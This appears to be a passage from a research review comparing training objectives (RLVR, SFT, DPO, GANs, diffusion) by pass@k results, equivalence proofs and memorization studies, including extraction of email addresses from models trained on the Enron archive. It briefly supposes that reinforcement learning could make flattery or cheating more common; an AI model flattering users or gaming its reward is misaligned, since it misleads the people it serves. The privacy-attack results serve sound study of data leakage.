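If post-training mostly selects from what pretraining supplied, reinforcement learning should add few new abilities. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. Models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) did better than their base models on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain this, since 24 of the 25 very hard school problems that a base model solved had at least one solution with valid reasoning.

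Two further results fit the data view well. Six reinforcement-learning algorithms performed about equally, and training a model on a stronger model's responses, known as distillation, did extend the range of problems the weaker model could solve.

In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, Chen Yang (2026) questions how often base models really overtake their RLVR-trained versions. Of nine public RLVR models, including four that Yue and colleagues had used, only one showed a crossover that narrowly passed a proper statistical test, and it failed after correction for multiple tests. Limits on response length also distorted the comparison, because base models reached them more often. With a longer limit and 1,060 new problems, two small RLVR models fell behind their base model, while two larger ones showed no clear loss.

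Yang also trained one base model in different ways. Four reinforcement-learning runs fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts and stayed behind up to 4,096, while supervised fine-tuning stayed ahead of it throughout. This suggests that the objective had an effect, but fine-tuning also supplies example solutions, so the data differed as well.

The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on the model it starts from. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch and applied reinforcement learning to its checkpoints. Applied directly, it increased the number of problems the model solved both at one attempt and at 32. Applied after supervised fine-tuning, it raised the score at one attempt but lowered it at 32. They infer that the narrowing comes from fine-tuning. But they tested only up to 32 attempts,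 and Yang's runs, which also started directly from a base model, fell behind that model only at about 200.

Bansal and colleagues also found that 10 billion extra tokens of mostly mathematical text increased the gains from reinforcement learning more than quadrupling the model's size did. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning can combine simple skills into new ones, but only if the model already has the simple skills. The reward can also matter. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model trained first with partial credit and then with all-or-nothing rewards mastered types of problem that its base model never solved.

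The improvements often come from small changes. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) let a base model write solutions to competition problems, but substituted the reinforcement-learned model's top token wherever the two models' top tokens differed. This changed about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain in accuracy. Making the base model begin with "Alright" recovered 35%. Sampling the base model's most likely solutions more often did not recover the gain on these problems, so training had done more than amplify the base model's existing preferences.

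In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Shan Yang (2026) compared 20 released models with the reasoning models they started from. Most of the gains came from finishing within the length limit or answering more reliably. Problems that the starting model failed in all eight attempts contributed at most 2.1 percentage points, after subtracting the reverse cases.

These results come from fairly small open models and concern ability rather than character. Reinforcement learning that adds no new abilities could still make flattery or cheating much more common, since human writing already contains plenty of both.

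### Average agreement and rare failures

The loss and the neighbour score are both averages, while many safety failures are rare. Suppose two models behave identically except on one prompt in 100,000, where the first gives a harmful response half the time and the second does so 0.1% of the time. On test data with only safe responses, their average losses per response would differ by about 0.000007, too little to notice. If each model answered ten million prompts a day, the first would give about 50 harmful responses daily and the second would give about one every ten days.

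Similar representations can also lead to different answers. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that they were similar mainly in how they processed the input, not in how they turned it into a decision. On one similarity measure, untrained networks scored 0.864 and trained ones 0.612, so part of the similarity came from shared architecture rather than learning.

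Average accuracy can hide large differences between problems. In Chen Yang's study, one base model solved each of two competition problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After reinforcement learning, its average accuracy had improved, but it solved one of these problems 105 times and never solved the other. Across the models in the study, the losses when models had many attempts came from the 2–3% of problems on which training had fixed the model on a wrong answer.

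The persona selection model may answer this objection. If traits tend to occur together, as emergent misalignment suggests, a model's everyday behaviour is evidence of how it would behave in rare situations. Two models that had learned the same character would then tend to fail in the same situations. But Marks and colleagues do not claim that the Assistant is one consistent character in every context, and consistency would matter most in the rare ones.

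### Two predictions about scale and data

If data and scale determine a model's safety properties, models trained on the same data with different objectives should differ less in those properties as they grow. This prediction is strongest for likelihood, diffusion and adversarial training, which share an optimum. For reward maximization, it depends on post-training continuing to select from what the model learned in pretraining. On the rival view, the difference between imitation and reward should persist at any size.

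The other prediction is that swapping the data under one objective should change behaviour more than swapping the objective on the same data. A fair test needs swaps of comparable size, because a model trained only on legal documents would obviously differ from one trained on the web. A more informative test would compare datasets and objectives that a developer might realistically choose between.

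## The view that many objectives differ mainly in name

The two previous views treat the training objectives as separate options. Other researchers have proved that several of them are the same loss with different weights, or reach the same optimum in different ways. Comparing GANs with diffusion models, or SFT with reinforcement learning, can therefore mislead, because a feature that affects behaviour may vary among methods with the same name and be shared by methods with different names.

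### Equivalences among objectives that fit data

The adversarial game looks least like likelihood training. Against the best possible discriminator, however, the generator's loss is a Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) up to constants. In full, Goodfellow and colleagues write it as

$$C(G) = -\log 4 + 2\,\mathrm{JSD}(p_{\text{data}} \,\|\, p_g).$$

The GAN loss is lowest, at about −1.39, when the generator matches the data distribution, which is also where forward KL is lowest. Elsewhere the two losses can differ greatly. A generator that reproduces half of the data perfectly and omits the other half has a GAN loss only 0.43 above the minimum, while its forward KL is infinite. These GAN loss values assume a perfect discriminator. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *On the Discrimination-Generalization Tradeoff in GANs*, point out that the set of possible discriminators should be large enough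 to identify the true distribution, but small enough that the generator does more than memorize the training samples.

The link is closer for diffusion. Kingma and Gao (2023), in *Understanding Diffusion Objectives as the ELBO with Simple Data Augmentation*, wrote all the common diffusion losses for images as

$$L_w = \frac{1}{2}\int w(\lambda)\; \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \varepsilon - \hat{\varepsilon} \rVert^2\right] d\lambda,$$

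where $\lambda$ is the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio, $\hat{\varepsilon}$ is the network's estimate of the noise $\varepsilon$, and $w$ is a weight for each noise level. If $w$ is 1 everywhere, minimizing this loss maximizes the evidence lower bound (ELBO), a lower bound on the log likelihood. A widely used version has $w = \mathrm{sech}(\lambda/2)$ instead, which peaks where signal and noise are equally strong. At $\lambda = 10$, where the signal is about 22,000 times as strong as the noise, the weight is 1/74 of its peak, so errors in the finest details of an image add little to the loss.

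Kingma and Gao conclude that common diffusion losses differ in substance only in how much weight they give each noise level. If that weight never decreases as the noise grows, the loss is the ELBO for images with random noise added. The weights don't matter if the network has enough capacity to make the best prediction at every noise level, because those predictions minimize the loss for any positive weights.

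For text, *Your Absorbing Discrete Diffusion Secretly Models the Conditional Distributions of Clean Data* (Ou, Nie and colleagues, 2024) proved that masked diffusion training is next-token training averaged over all possible token orders. A three-word sentence, for example, can be predicted in six orders. An ordinary language model learns only the left-to-right order, while a masked diffusion model learns all six, including the one that starts with the last word and then predicts the middle word from it. *Autoregressive Diffusion Models* (2021) had already equated any-order models with masked diffusion in the limit of infinitely many steps. By the chain rule of probability, a perfect model gives a sentence the same total probability in every order, but an imperfect model generally gives it different probabilities in different orders.

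### Reinforcement learning as fitting a distribution

KL-penalized reinforcement learning also fits a distribution, but its target is the starting model reweighted by $\exp(r/\beta)$ rather than the data distribution. DPO has the same target but trains on fixed preference pairs. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) connects this formula to the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics and to control theory from the 2000s, and notes that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

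Korbak and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty works because it fits the model to a target distribution, not because it maximizes reward. Maximizing reward without the penalty makes the model degenerate, and methods that minimize the forward KL to a target distribution get comparable results without reinforcement learning. Korbak and colleagues therefore consider "reinforcement learning" a correct but unhelpful description of the penalized method.

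Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that RLHF and DPO have the same optimum as maximum likelihood if the reward model and the language model can represent the same functions and training finds the exact optimum. This is the likelihood of the human preference labels, not of a body of text, so the proof does not mean that RLHF makes a model imitate its data.

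In practice, training on fresh samples with a reward model usually beats training on fixed preference pairs. This is puzzling, because fitting a reward model can only lose information about the preferences, and sampling from the language model adds none. Swamy and colleagues tested several explanations on a summarization task, using the same optimizer for both approaches. Their results best supported the explanation that judging a summary is easier than writing one. If so, a reward model can learn a simple standard from limited data, and reinforcement learning has to search only among the language models that are best by some simple standard. Under this explanation, the two methods have the same optimum in theory but learn differently from a finite set of preferences.

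### What the shared optimum implies

Likelihood, diffusion and adversarial training share an optimum, so any difference between the finished models must come from finite data, limited capacity or the course of training. Such differences may therefore shrink with scale.

In a small test of this view, Ou and colleagues trained models with the same architecture and data on four losses that they had proved equivalent, then measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. The results were similar but not identical, which they attribute to gradient estimates on finite data leading the models to different local optima. On one test set, perplexity ranged from 107.9 to 111.7 among small models and from 75.2 to 82.1 among medium ones. The spread, relative to the lowest perplexity, was wider among the medium models on four of the five test sets. The differences therefore showed no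 sign of shrinking with scale, but two sizes cannot establish a trend, and part of the spread may come from measurement, since Ou and colleagues computed each model's perplexity with its own loss.

On a finite training set, the shared optimum is a model that only copies its training examples. With $N$ distinct training examples, the likelihood loss is lowest for a model that gives each one a probability of $1/N$ and everything else zero. *Generalization Error of GAN from the Discriminator's Perspective* (2021) notes that a GAN has the same optimum. In *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (2026), Bechara, Neogi and colleagues prove the corresponding result for diffusion on discrete data such as tokens. When they simulated the optimum for one kind of noise, every sample matched its nearest training example in more than 98.8% of its tokens.

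Diffusion models therefore produce new images only because they miss the optimum of their objective, as *Does Generation Require Memorization?* (2025) points out. Bechara and colleagues attribute this to architecture. A network that uses only a small window around each pixel, and treats all positions alike, can learn which patches are common but not which whole image each patch belongs to, so it recombines them. They derived a formula for the best such network and compared its predictions with those of trained networks. On small photographs reduced to eight pixel values, the formula and the trained networks gave the same most likely value 92% of the time with 3×3 windows and 82% with 7×7 windows. In these cases the architecture determines much of what the model generates, although the objective still defines what the model is trained to fit.

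The effect of scale thus depends on what grows. More data brings the shared optimum closer to the true distribution, while a larger network or longer training on the same data can bring the model closer to copying. Kaiser and Kollmann (2026) found in *Beyond Sample Copying* that as diffusion models grew and trained for longer, their predictions partway through generating an image moved relatively closer to the training data. Models with different objectives could become more alike in either case, but with fixed data they would do so by memorizing the same examples.

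Agreement between models does not show that they have learned everything important. In earlier experiments, diffusion models trained on separate parts of a dataset converged to nearly the same distribution once they had enough images. *Memorisation, convergence and generalisation in generative models* (Maillard and Goldt, 2026) analyses simpler, linear models exactly. It finds that such convergence shows that the models match the bulk of the data, but not that they have recovered its main underlying factors.

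Reward maximization has a different optimum, so increasing scale does not necessarily remove its effect. If the reward favours flattery, extra capacity brings the model closer to an optimum at which it flatters.

### Binary rewards and the choice among optimal policies

Shi and colleagues give two reasons why training runs can end in different places however much data they have. One loss can have many global minima, or two losses can each have a single minimum in a different place. Rewards that mark an answer only as right or wrong, as in much RLVR, lead to many global minima. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) illustrates this with a starting model that has five possible answers.

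| | Answer 1 (right) | Answer 2 (right) | Answer 3 (right) | Answer 4 (wrong) | Answer 5 (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Filtered model | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0 | 0 |
| Always answer 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last two models both earn the maximum reward of 1, as does any other mixture of the three right answers, so infinitely many policies are optimal under the reward alone. The KL penalty separates them by favoring policies with a lower divergence from the starting model. This divergence is 0.69 for the filtered model, which is the starting model with its wrong answers removed, and 2.30 for the model that always gives answer 1. Dymetman proves that as $\beta$ approaches zero, the target approaches the filtered model.

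With a binary reward, then, the target keeps the starting model's variety among right answers even when $\beta$ is very small, so the target does not explain why a trained model loses that variety. Dymetman attributes the loss to the model's limited ability to represent the target. Giving all the right answers in their original proportions is harder to learn than giving one of them every time. A model that can't learn the proportions has to trade accuracy against variety, and a small $\beta$ favours accuracy. Suppose one imperfect model is right 93% of the time with the proportions intact, and another is right 98% of the time but gives answer 3 in 88% of cases. The penalized objective is higher for the second model when $\beta$ is below about 0.064.

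Dymetman also computed the effect exactly for sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, where a sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match. The policy chose each token from the previous one alone, so it could not represent the filtered model. At $\beta = 0.2$, it put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, three of the nine correct sequences. At $\beta = 0.1$, it put 97% on 000 alone. Minimizing the forward KL from the filtered model to the same kind of policy kept much more variety, but the resulting policy produced correct sequences only 39% of the time, barely above the starting model's 35%. No setting in this experiment gave both high accuracy and the original variety.

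More capacity alone did not solve the problem. A policy that could represent the filtered model still collapsed when training began at a small $\beta$, because it moved toward a single right answer early on. Starting from a solution found at a larger $\beta$ greatly reduced the collapse. The example is tiny, but it shows that how training proceeds can matter even when the objective and the architecture both allow a better result.

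### Features that cut across the labels

These results suggest describing an objective by its features rather than its name. Five features seem most likely to matter: where the optimum lies, whose samples the model trains on, whether training lowers the probability of bad examples, how the objective weights errors, and how strongly training optimizes it. The table compares objectives on the first three.

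| Objective | Optimum with unlimited data and capacity | Samples used to train the model | Pushes bad examples down? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token likelihood, including SFT | The data distribution | From the dataset | Only because probabilities sum to one |
| Diffusion | The data distribution | From the dataset, with noise or masks added | As for likelihood |
| GAN | The data distribution | The generator's own | Yes, detected fakes |
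| DPO | The starting model reweighted by reward | Fixed pairs | Yes, rejected responses |
| Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty | The starting model reweighted by reward | The model's own | Usually |
| Reinforcement learning without a penalty | Any mixture of the top-scoring responses | The model's own | Usually |

A GAN has the same optimum as likelihood training but resembles reinforcement learning in the other two columns. A safety difference between GANs and diffusion models could therefore come from a feature that GANs share with RLHF.

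Lv, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training*, make a similar comparison for post-training. They write the gradients of SFT and the common reinforcement-learning algorithms as a product of four parts:

$$\mathbb{1}_{\text{stable}} \cdot \frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} \cdot \hat{A} \cdot \nabla \pi_\theta.$$

The first part switches off updates that could make training unstable. The second sets each token's weight, usually giving more to unlikely tokens. Its $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ need not be the frozen starting model. The advantage $\hat{A}$ sets how far to raise or lower the probability of each response, and $\nabla \pi_\theta$ turns that into a change in the parameters. In SFT, $\hat{A}$ is 1 for every example. GRPO calculates it by subtracting the group's average reward from each response's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the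 group's rewards. If two of eight responses are right, each right one gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58.

Lv and colleagues conclude that SFT and reinforcement learning optimize a common objective, which is the expected reward minus a penalty for departing from example responses. Changing the size of the penalty moves the optimum, so two methods that share this formula can still lead to different behaviour.

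Training a model to make bad responses less likely can matter as much as the source of the samples. *Aletheia* (2026) removed parts of GRPO one at a time in models that judge computer code. The advantage of training on the model's own good responses, instead of a fixed set, fell from 13.6% to 8.6% as the models grew. At every size, a method that included bad responses but used fresh samples only part of the time did better than one that used only fresh, good responses.

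DPO also makes bad examples less likely, but its loss depends only on the gap in likelihood between the preferred and rejected responses. The loss can therefore fall while both responses become less likely. *Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance* (2026) lists several variants designed to ensure that the preferred response becomes more likely.

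Two methods can reward the same answers but weight them differently. In a theoretical model in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026), SFT at first raises the probability of the most common correct answer in its data much more than that of the others, while reinforcement learning raises the probability of all correct answers almost equally. DPO weights each pair of answers by how badly the model currently ranks them. *Direct Preference Optimization* reports that a version without this weighting could cause the model to degenerate.

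How hard training optimizes depends on the starting model as well as the objective's settings. Dymetman calculates that for the target to reach 90% right answers, $\beta$ must be 0.23 if the starting model is right 10% of the time, and 0.45 if it is right half the time. Two developers who use the same $\beta$ may therefore be asking for very different changes. For diffusion models, the length of training also matters. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) reports that image models began copying training images at a certain point, and that stopping one model's training there gave good new images.

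If these features matter more than the objectives' names, two reinforcement-learning runs with very different penalties could differ more in safety than an RLHF model and a DPO model trained toward the same target.

### When the objective produces the data

Reinforcement learning also complicates the dispute between the objective and the data, because it generates its own training examples. The gradient of the expected reward is

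$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)\, \nabla \log \pi(y)].$$

If the reward is 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, wrong answers contribute nothing to the reinforcement learning gradient. That gradient equals the SFT gradient on the model's own right answers, multiplied by the share of answers that are right. A developer who samples responses, keeps the right ones and takes one step of SFT on them is therefore also taking a step of reinforcement learning. One could equally well describe this as a new objective or as SFT on new data.

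*On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) varied only the source of the data. In one version, the model sampled new responses throughout training and learned from those that were right and short enough. In the other, it generated a larger batch, applied the same filter, trained on the remaining responses for one epoch and repeated the cycle seven times. Both versions used the same number of questions and the same SFT loss. The paper concludes that fresh samples from the current model, rather than a complex objective, are the main reason such training works.

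Researchers can thus compare SFT with reinforcement learning in two ways. They can give both methods the same prompts and let the responses differ, which measures the full effect of choosing one method over the other. Or they can record the responses from a reinforcement-learning run and train a second model on them with SFT, which holds the data fixed and isolates the effect of the loss. If a safety problem came entirely from the responses that reinforcement learning generates, researchers would attribute it to the objective if they used the first comparison and to the data if they used the second.

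## Copying of training data

*A Minimal Masked Diffusion Language Model as an Associative Memory* (2026) notes that most families of generative models are prone to copying their training data. Researchers do not yet know whether one objective causes more copying than another when two models train on the same data and produce output of equal quality. GANs have generally copied less than diffusion models trained on the same images. With text, a diffusion model leaked far fewer email addresses than an autoregressive model. Neither result settles the question, because no experiment has yet held everything else equal, and the amount of data and length of training can affect copying more than the objective does.

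### GANs and diffusion models on images

Copies are rare in most well-trained image models, so researchers need many samples to find them. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Carlini, Hayes and colleagues (2023) drew about a million images from each of seven published models (five GANs and two diffusion models) trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs. They counted a generated image as a copy if it was unusually close to one training image compared with its distance to the 50 nearest training images.

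The researchers measured image quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the features of generated images with those of real ones and is lower for better models. The best GAN and the best diffusion model both scored 2.9, but the researchers extracted 150 training images from the GAN and 301 from the diffusion model. The other four GANs had worse scores, from 4.6 to 13.0, and yielded between 49 and 95 images each. A better score did not always mean more copying, since the GAN that scored 4.6 yielded fewer images than one that scored 11.3.

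Carlini and colleagues also trained their own models and tried to identify which images each had been trained on. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, they identified about half of the training images for diffusion models but under 30% for GANs, even with access to the GANs' discriminators, which a developer doesn't need to release. Their explanation is that a diffusion model is trained directly to reconstruct its images, while a GAN's generator receives information about them only through the discriminator.

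The seven published models differed in much besides their objectives, including their networks and how long they had trained. The objective may affect how many images a model copies, but which ones it copies depends largely on the images themselves. Of the 361 images that a StyleGAN (a widely used type of GAN) reproduced, 244 were among the 1,280 that Carlini and colleagues had extracted from diffusion models. Chance would have produced an overlap of about ten.

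In a second comparison, *Beware of diffusion models for synthesizing medical images*, Akbar, Wang and Eklund (2023) trained a StyleGAN and a diffusion model on brain scans and on chest X-rays. They took 1,000 generated images from each model, found the training image that correlated best with each one, and averaged the correlations.

| Training images | Correlation, diffusion | Correlation, StyleGAN | FID, diffusion | FID, StyleGAN |
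|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23,478 brain slices | 0.985 | 0.930 | 15.9 | 44.9 |
| 91,271 brain slices | 0.957 | 0.919 | 27.5 | 25.3 |
| 1,300 chest X-rays | 0.879 | 0.838 | 57.5 | 54.7 |
| 5,216 chest X-rays | 0.853 | 0.844 | 53.8 | 33.1 |

The diffusion model's images were closer to the training data in all four cases. The GAN had the better FID in three of them, so higher quality does not explain the difference. But the gap almost vanished on the larger set of X-rays. A high correlation is also weaker evidence than a count of copies, because chest X-rays look alike and neighbouring slices of one brain are nearly identical. The training runs were not matched either. For the brain scans, the StyleGAN trained for three days on eight processors, while the diffusion model trained for 22 days on a single, older one.

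FID is a poor test of whether two models are equally good, because a model that copied its whole training set would get an excellent score. Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, measured a diffusion model's FID against both training images and unseen images as the model went from producing new images to producing copies. The two scores stayed nearly equal throughout. Copying could not have changed the FID much in Carlini and colleagues' comparison, where a few hundred images in a million were copies, but it may partly explain the diffusion model's low FID on the smaller set of brain scans.

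Sebag, Franceschi and colleagues (2025), in *On the MIA Vulnerability Gap Between Private GANs and Diffusion Models*, looked for a theoretical reason for the gap (MIA stands for membership inference attack). They studied models trained with differential privacy, which limits the influence of any one example by capping its gradient and adding noise. In a GAN, only the discriminator needs this treatment, because the generator never uses the real data directly. Their argument runs through stability, meaning how little a model changes when one example is removed from its training set:

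$$\text{advantage} \le 2\,Q\,L_s\,\beta, \qquad \beta \le \frac{2\,L\,C}{m}\sum_t \alpha_t.$$

The advantage is the attacker's rate of correct identifications minus its rate of false alarms. $\beta$ bounds the change in the loss when one of the $m$ training examples is missing, $C$ is the cap on each gradient, and $\alpha_t$ is the learning rate at step $t$. $L$ measures how sharply the loss changes with the model's parameters, $L_s$ measures how sharply the attacker's score changes with the loss, and $Q$ measures how concentrated those scores can be.

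Sebag and colleagues argue that diffusion models have a larger $\beta$ because they usually train for more steps and because their loss puts heavy weights on low noise levels. The weight in their formula is

$$\lambda(\sigma) = \frac{\sigma^2 + \sigma_{\text{data}}^2}{(\sigma\,\sigma_{\text{data}})^2}.$$

If $\sigma_{\text{data}}$ is 0.5, the weight is 8 at a noise level of 0.5 and about 10,000 at a noise level of 0.01. With a weight that large, a small change in the parameters can greatly change the loss.

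This explanation is only suggestive. The formulas give upper bounds, and a higher bound for diffusion models does not prove that they leak more. The argument about weights also assumes that $\lambda$ multiplies the error in the predicted noise. If $\lambda$ multiplies the error in the predicted clean image instead, the growth disappears, because the squared error in the image is $\sigma^2$ times the squared error in the noise.

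The experiments used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and measured the attack's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random training image above a random unseen one. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Without privacy protection, the AUC was 0.74 for the GAN and 0.75 for the diffusion model. With the weakest protection tested, it was 0.53 for the GAN and 0.60 for the diffusion model. With the strictest, a GAN with an improved training schedule matched the diffusion model in quality (FID 73.2 against 72.9), and the AUCs were 0.48 and 0.52. The gap persisted at equal quality but was small, and it may partly reflect the attacks, which used different scores and decision rules for the two kinds of model. The study tested only whether an attacker could identify training images, not whether the models reproduced them.

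Together, the image studies make it likely that diffusion models copy somewhat more training data than GANs at ordinary settings. But those settings include when to stop training, and for diffusion models this has a very large effect on how much they copy.

### Why diffusion models mostly produce new images

A diffusion model that minimized its training loss exactly would only copy its training data. In *On Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Gu, Du and colleagues (2023) tested when trained models come close to this optimum. They counted a generated image as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest. None of 10,000 samples was a copy when they trained a model on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. When they used only 1,000 training images and ten times the usual number of passes over the data, more than 90% of samples were copies.

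The count of zero is consistent with the 301 copies that Carlini and colleagues found. They drew a hundred times as many images and used a different test, and a single sample of 10,000 images can easily miss copies that occur at a rate of a few per 10,000.

Gu and colleagues then looked for the largest dataset at which 90% of a model's samples would be copies of training images. For their standard network this limit was about 1,000 images, and for one 2.5 times as wide it was about 5,000. Shrinking the images from 32 pixels across to 8 raised this limit to about 8,000. Most surprisingly, attaching random labels to the full set of 50,000 training images raised the share of copies from zero to more than 65%, probably because labels divide the data into smaller groups that are each easier to copy. The denoising objective was the same in all these experiments.

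The timing of copying explains much of this. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) trained diffusion models on between 128 and 32,768 small greyscale photographs of faces. Good new images appeared after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the size of the dataset. Copies appeared after about 300 steps per image in the dataset, so copying would begin at around 300,000 steps with 1,000 images and around 3 million with 10,000. A developer who stops training between the two points gets good images without copies, and each added training image lengthens that interval.

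Bonnaire and colleagues found that copying began later in training with larger datasets, even when they used the whole dataset at every step. After a given number of steps, every model had therefore used each of its images equally often. This ruled out the explanation that copying begins later because each image is repeated less often in a larger dataset, as happens when batches have a fixed size.

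They attribute the delay to the shape of the exact solution. At low noise, it pulls every noisy image sharply toward the nearest training example. Neural networks learn smooth functions first, and the smooth part of the solution is almost the same for any sample of faces. The sharp part depends on the particular images and takes far longer to learn. Each image contributes $1/n$ of the average loss over $n$ images, so it makes sense that the pull toward any one of them develops more slowly in a larger dataset. If the dataset is large enough relative to the network, the sharp part never forms, however long training continues.

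In *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025) found the same proportionality in much larger networks. They trained diffusion models with about half a billion parameters on 2,048 to 16,384 images from CIFAR-10. By the end of training, the share of generated images that were copies ranged from 100% for the smaller datasets to 1% for the largest. Stopping training on the largest dataset just before copying began gave no copies and an FID of 5.4. In another experiment, two models trained on separate sets of 2,048 faces produced nearly identical images from the same noise until copying began, after which each model's images became more like its own training set.

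The pattern also holds for text. Favero and colleagues trained a masked diffusion model with 165 million parameters on extracts of 16,384 to 262,144 characters from text8, a dataset drawn from Wikipedia. The model first improved on unseen text and later produced exact or nearly exact copies of its training text, again after a time proportional to the amount of data. Favero's thesis, *The Physics of Data and Tasks*, describes training as a race between generalization and memorization.

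Model size affects when copying begins. In Bonnaire and colleagues' experiments, doubling a network's width halved both the training time needed to produce good images and the time before copying began. Marion and Wu also found that larger models, up to 201 million parameters, began copying sooner but produced better images before they did. They consider the question of why large diffusion models do not memorize "largely resolved", because the training time needed to memorize grows with the dataset and developers stop long before reaching it.

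That is convincing for a model's typical output, but less so for individual images. Carlini and colleagues generated 175 million images with Stable Diffusion, which was trained on 160 million, and found near-copies of 107 training images. They searched for copies of the images that occurred most often in the training data, and most of the 107 had at least 100 near-duplicates there. If a model's tendency to copy an image depends on that image's share of the loss, 100 copies of an image should have the same effect as one copy in a dataset a hundredth of the size. Stopping training early can therefore prevent the model from copying nearly all images but still come too late for some heavily duplicated ones.

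Models can copy some training examples more readily than others even when the data contains no duplicates. In *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples*, Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion models on 20,000 distinct artificial strings generated from a simple grammar. The models first copied the strings made of the most common parts, and they took longer to copy datasets with more rare combinations. Carlini and colleagues had found the opposite tendency: unusual images were slightly easier to identify as training data. The two studies measured different things in very different data, so they don't establish which kind of example is most at risk in a commercial model.

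None of these timing experiments included GANs or autoregressive models. They do show that diffusion models trained with the same objective can produce no copies or only copies, depending on the dataset and when training stops. A fair comparison of two objectives would have to measure copying throughout training rather than compare one finished model of each kind.

### A comparison on the same text

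The closest thing to a matched comparison is a study of language models. In *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained an autoregressive model and a masked diffusion model, each with 1.1 billion parameters, on the same public web text with the same tokenizer and compute ($10^{21}$ arithmetic operations). Each model then trained for one pass on the Enron emails, a public archive of messages from the former energy company that contains real people's contact details.

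The test used 3,000 passages that contained an email address. Luo and colleagues gave each model the 100 tokens before the address and estimated $p_z$, the probability that it would complete the address exactly in one attempt. The probability of at least one success in $n$ attempts is then

$$1 - (1 - p_z)^n.$$

They counted an address as extractable if the model had at least a 50% chance of producing it at least once in 10,000 attempts. A model meets this low bar if it produces the right address about once in 14,400 attempts. A stricter 99% threshold requires about one success in 2,200. They ran the same test on 3,000 phone numbers, and also tested LLaDA-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, after the same pass over the emails.

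| Model | Tokens filled in at each step | Email addresses, 50% threshold | Email addresses, 99% threshold | Phone numbers, 50% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive, 1.1 billion | One | 213 | 139 | 5 |
| Diffusion, 1.1 billion | All at once | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Diffusion, 1.1 billion | One | 16 | 7 | 0 |
| LLaDA-8B | All at once | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| LLaDA-8B | One | 179 | 122 | 23 |

At equal size and compute, the autoregressive model gave away 13 times as many addresses as the diffusion model.

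The table also shows that diffusion models copy more when they generate text in more steps. A model that fills several gaps in one step chooses each token separately. Suppose each name is one token, and the model has learned that an address is equally likely to be ann.lee or bob.ray. Filling both gaps at once gives ann.lee a quarter of the time, and half of the results are mixtures such as ann.ray. If the model fills one gap first, it can use that token to choose the other, and it produces ann.lee half the time. For an address of six such tokens, the chance would be 1 in 64 in a single step and 1 in 2 in six steps.

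Luo and colleagues prove a general version of this. If correctly filled tokens never make the remaining ones harder to predict, then splitting a step into smaller ones, in the same order, cannot lower the chance of an exact copy. In their experiments with 1, 2, 5 and 10 steps, and with one step per token, the success rate rose with the number of steps. A developer who generates text in fewer steps to save time will therefore also tend to see less copying. But the number of steps cannot explain the gap between the two 1.1-billion-parameter models, because the diffusion model yielded only 16 addresses even when it filled in one token at a time.

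The form of the prompt may explain part of it. When an autoregressive model trains on the Enron emails, it predicts every address from the text before it, which is the same task as in the test. A masked diffusion model learns to fill random gaps instead. If six tokens of an address follow a 100-token opening, LLaDA's masking rule would hide only those six tokens of the passage about once in 180 billion draws. Luo and colleagues suggest that random masking makes it harder to learn long continuous passages, and that autoregressive training suits the test.

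Someone trying to recover text from a diffusion language model can use the words after it as well as the words before it. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026) tests these models by having them fill gaps in text. One version of the test checks whether a known response can be used to recover the private prompt behind it. The test Luo and colleagues used cannot detect leaks of that kind, so their figure of 16 may understate what the diffusion model stored.

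The diffusion model may also have reproduced fewer addresses because it learned less from the archive overall. Masked training produces fewer predictions per pass over a text, so models trained with equal compute may differ in quality. Luo and colleagues do not report how well the two models predict new emails.

Luo and colleagues tested whether their diffusion models had learned something specific to the Enron emails in their training data. The models reconstructed Enron text more successfully than spam emails they had not trained on. However, corporate correspondence differs from spam in style and subject, so a model that had learned only how Enron employees write could have produced the same result. Enron messages left out of training would have been a better control.

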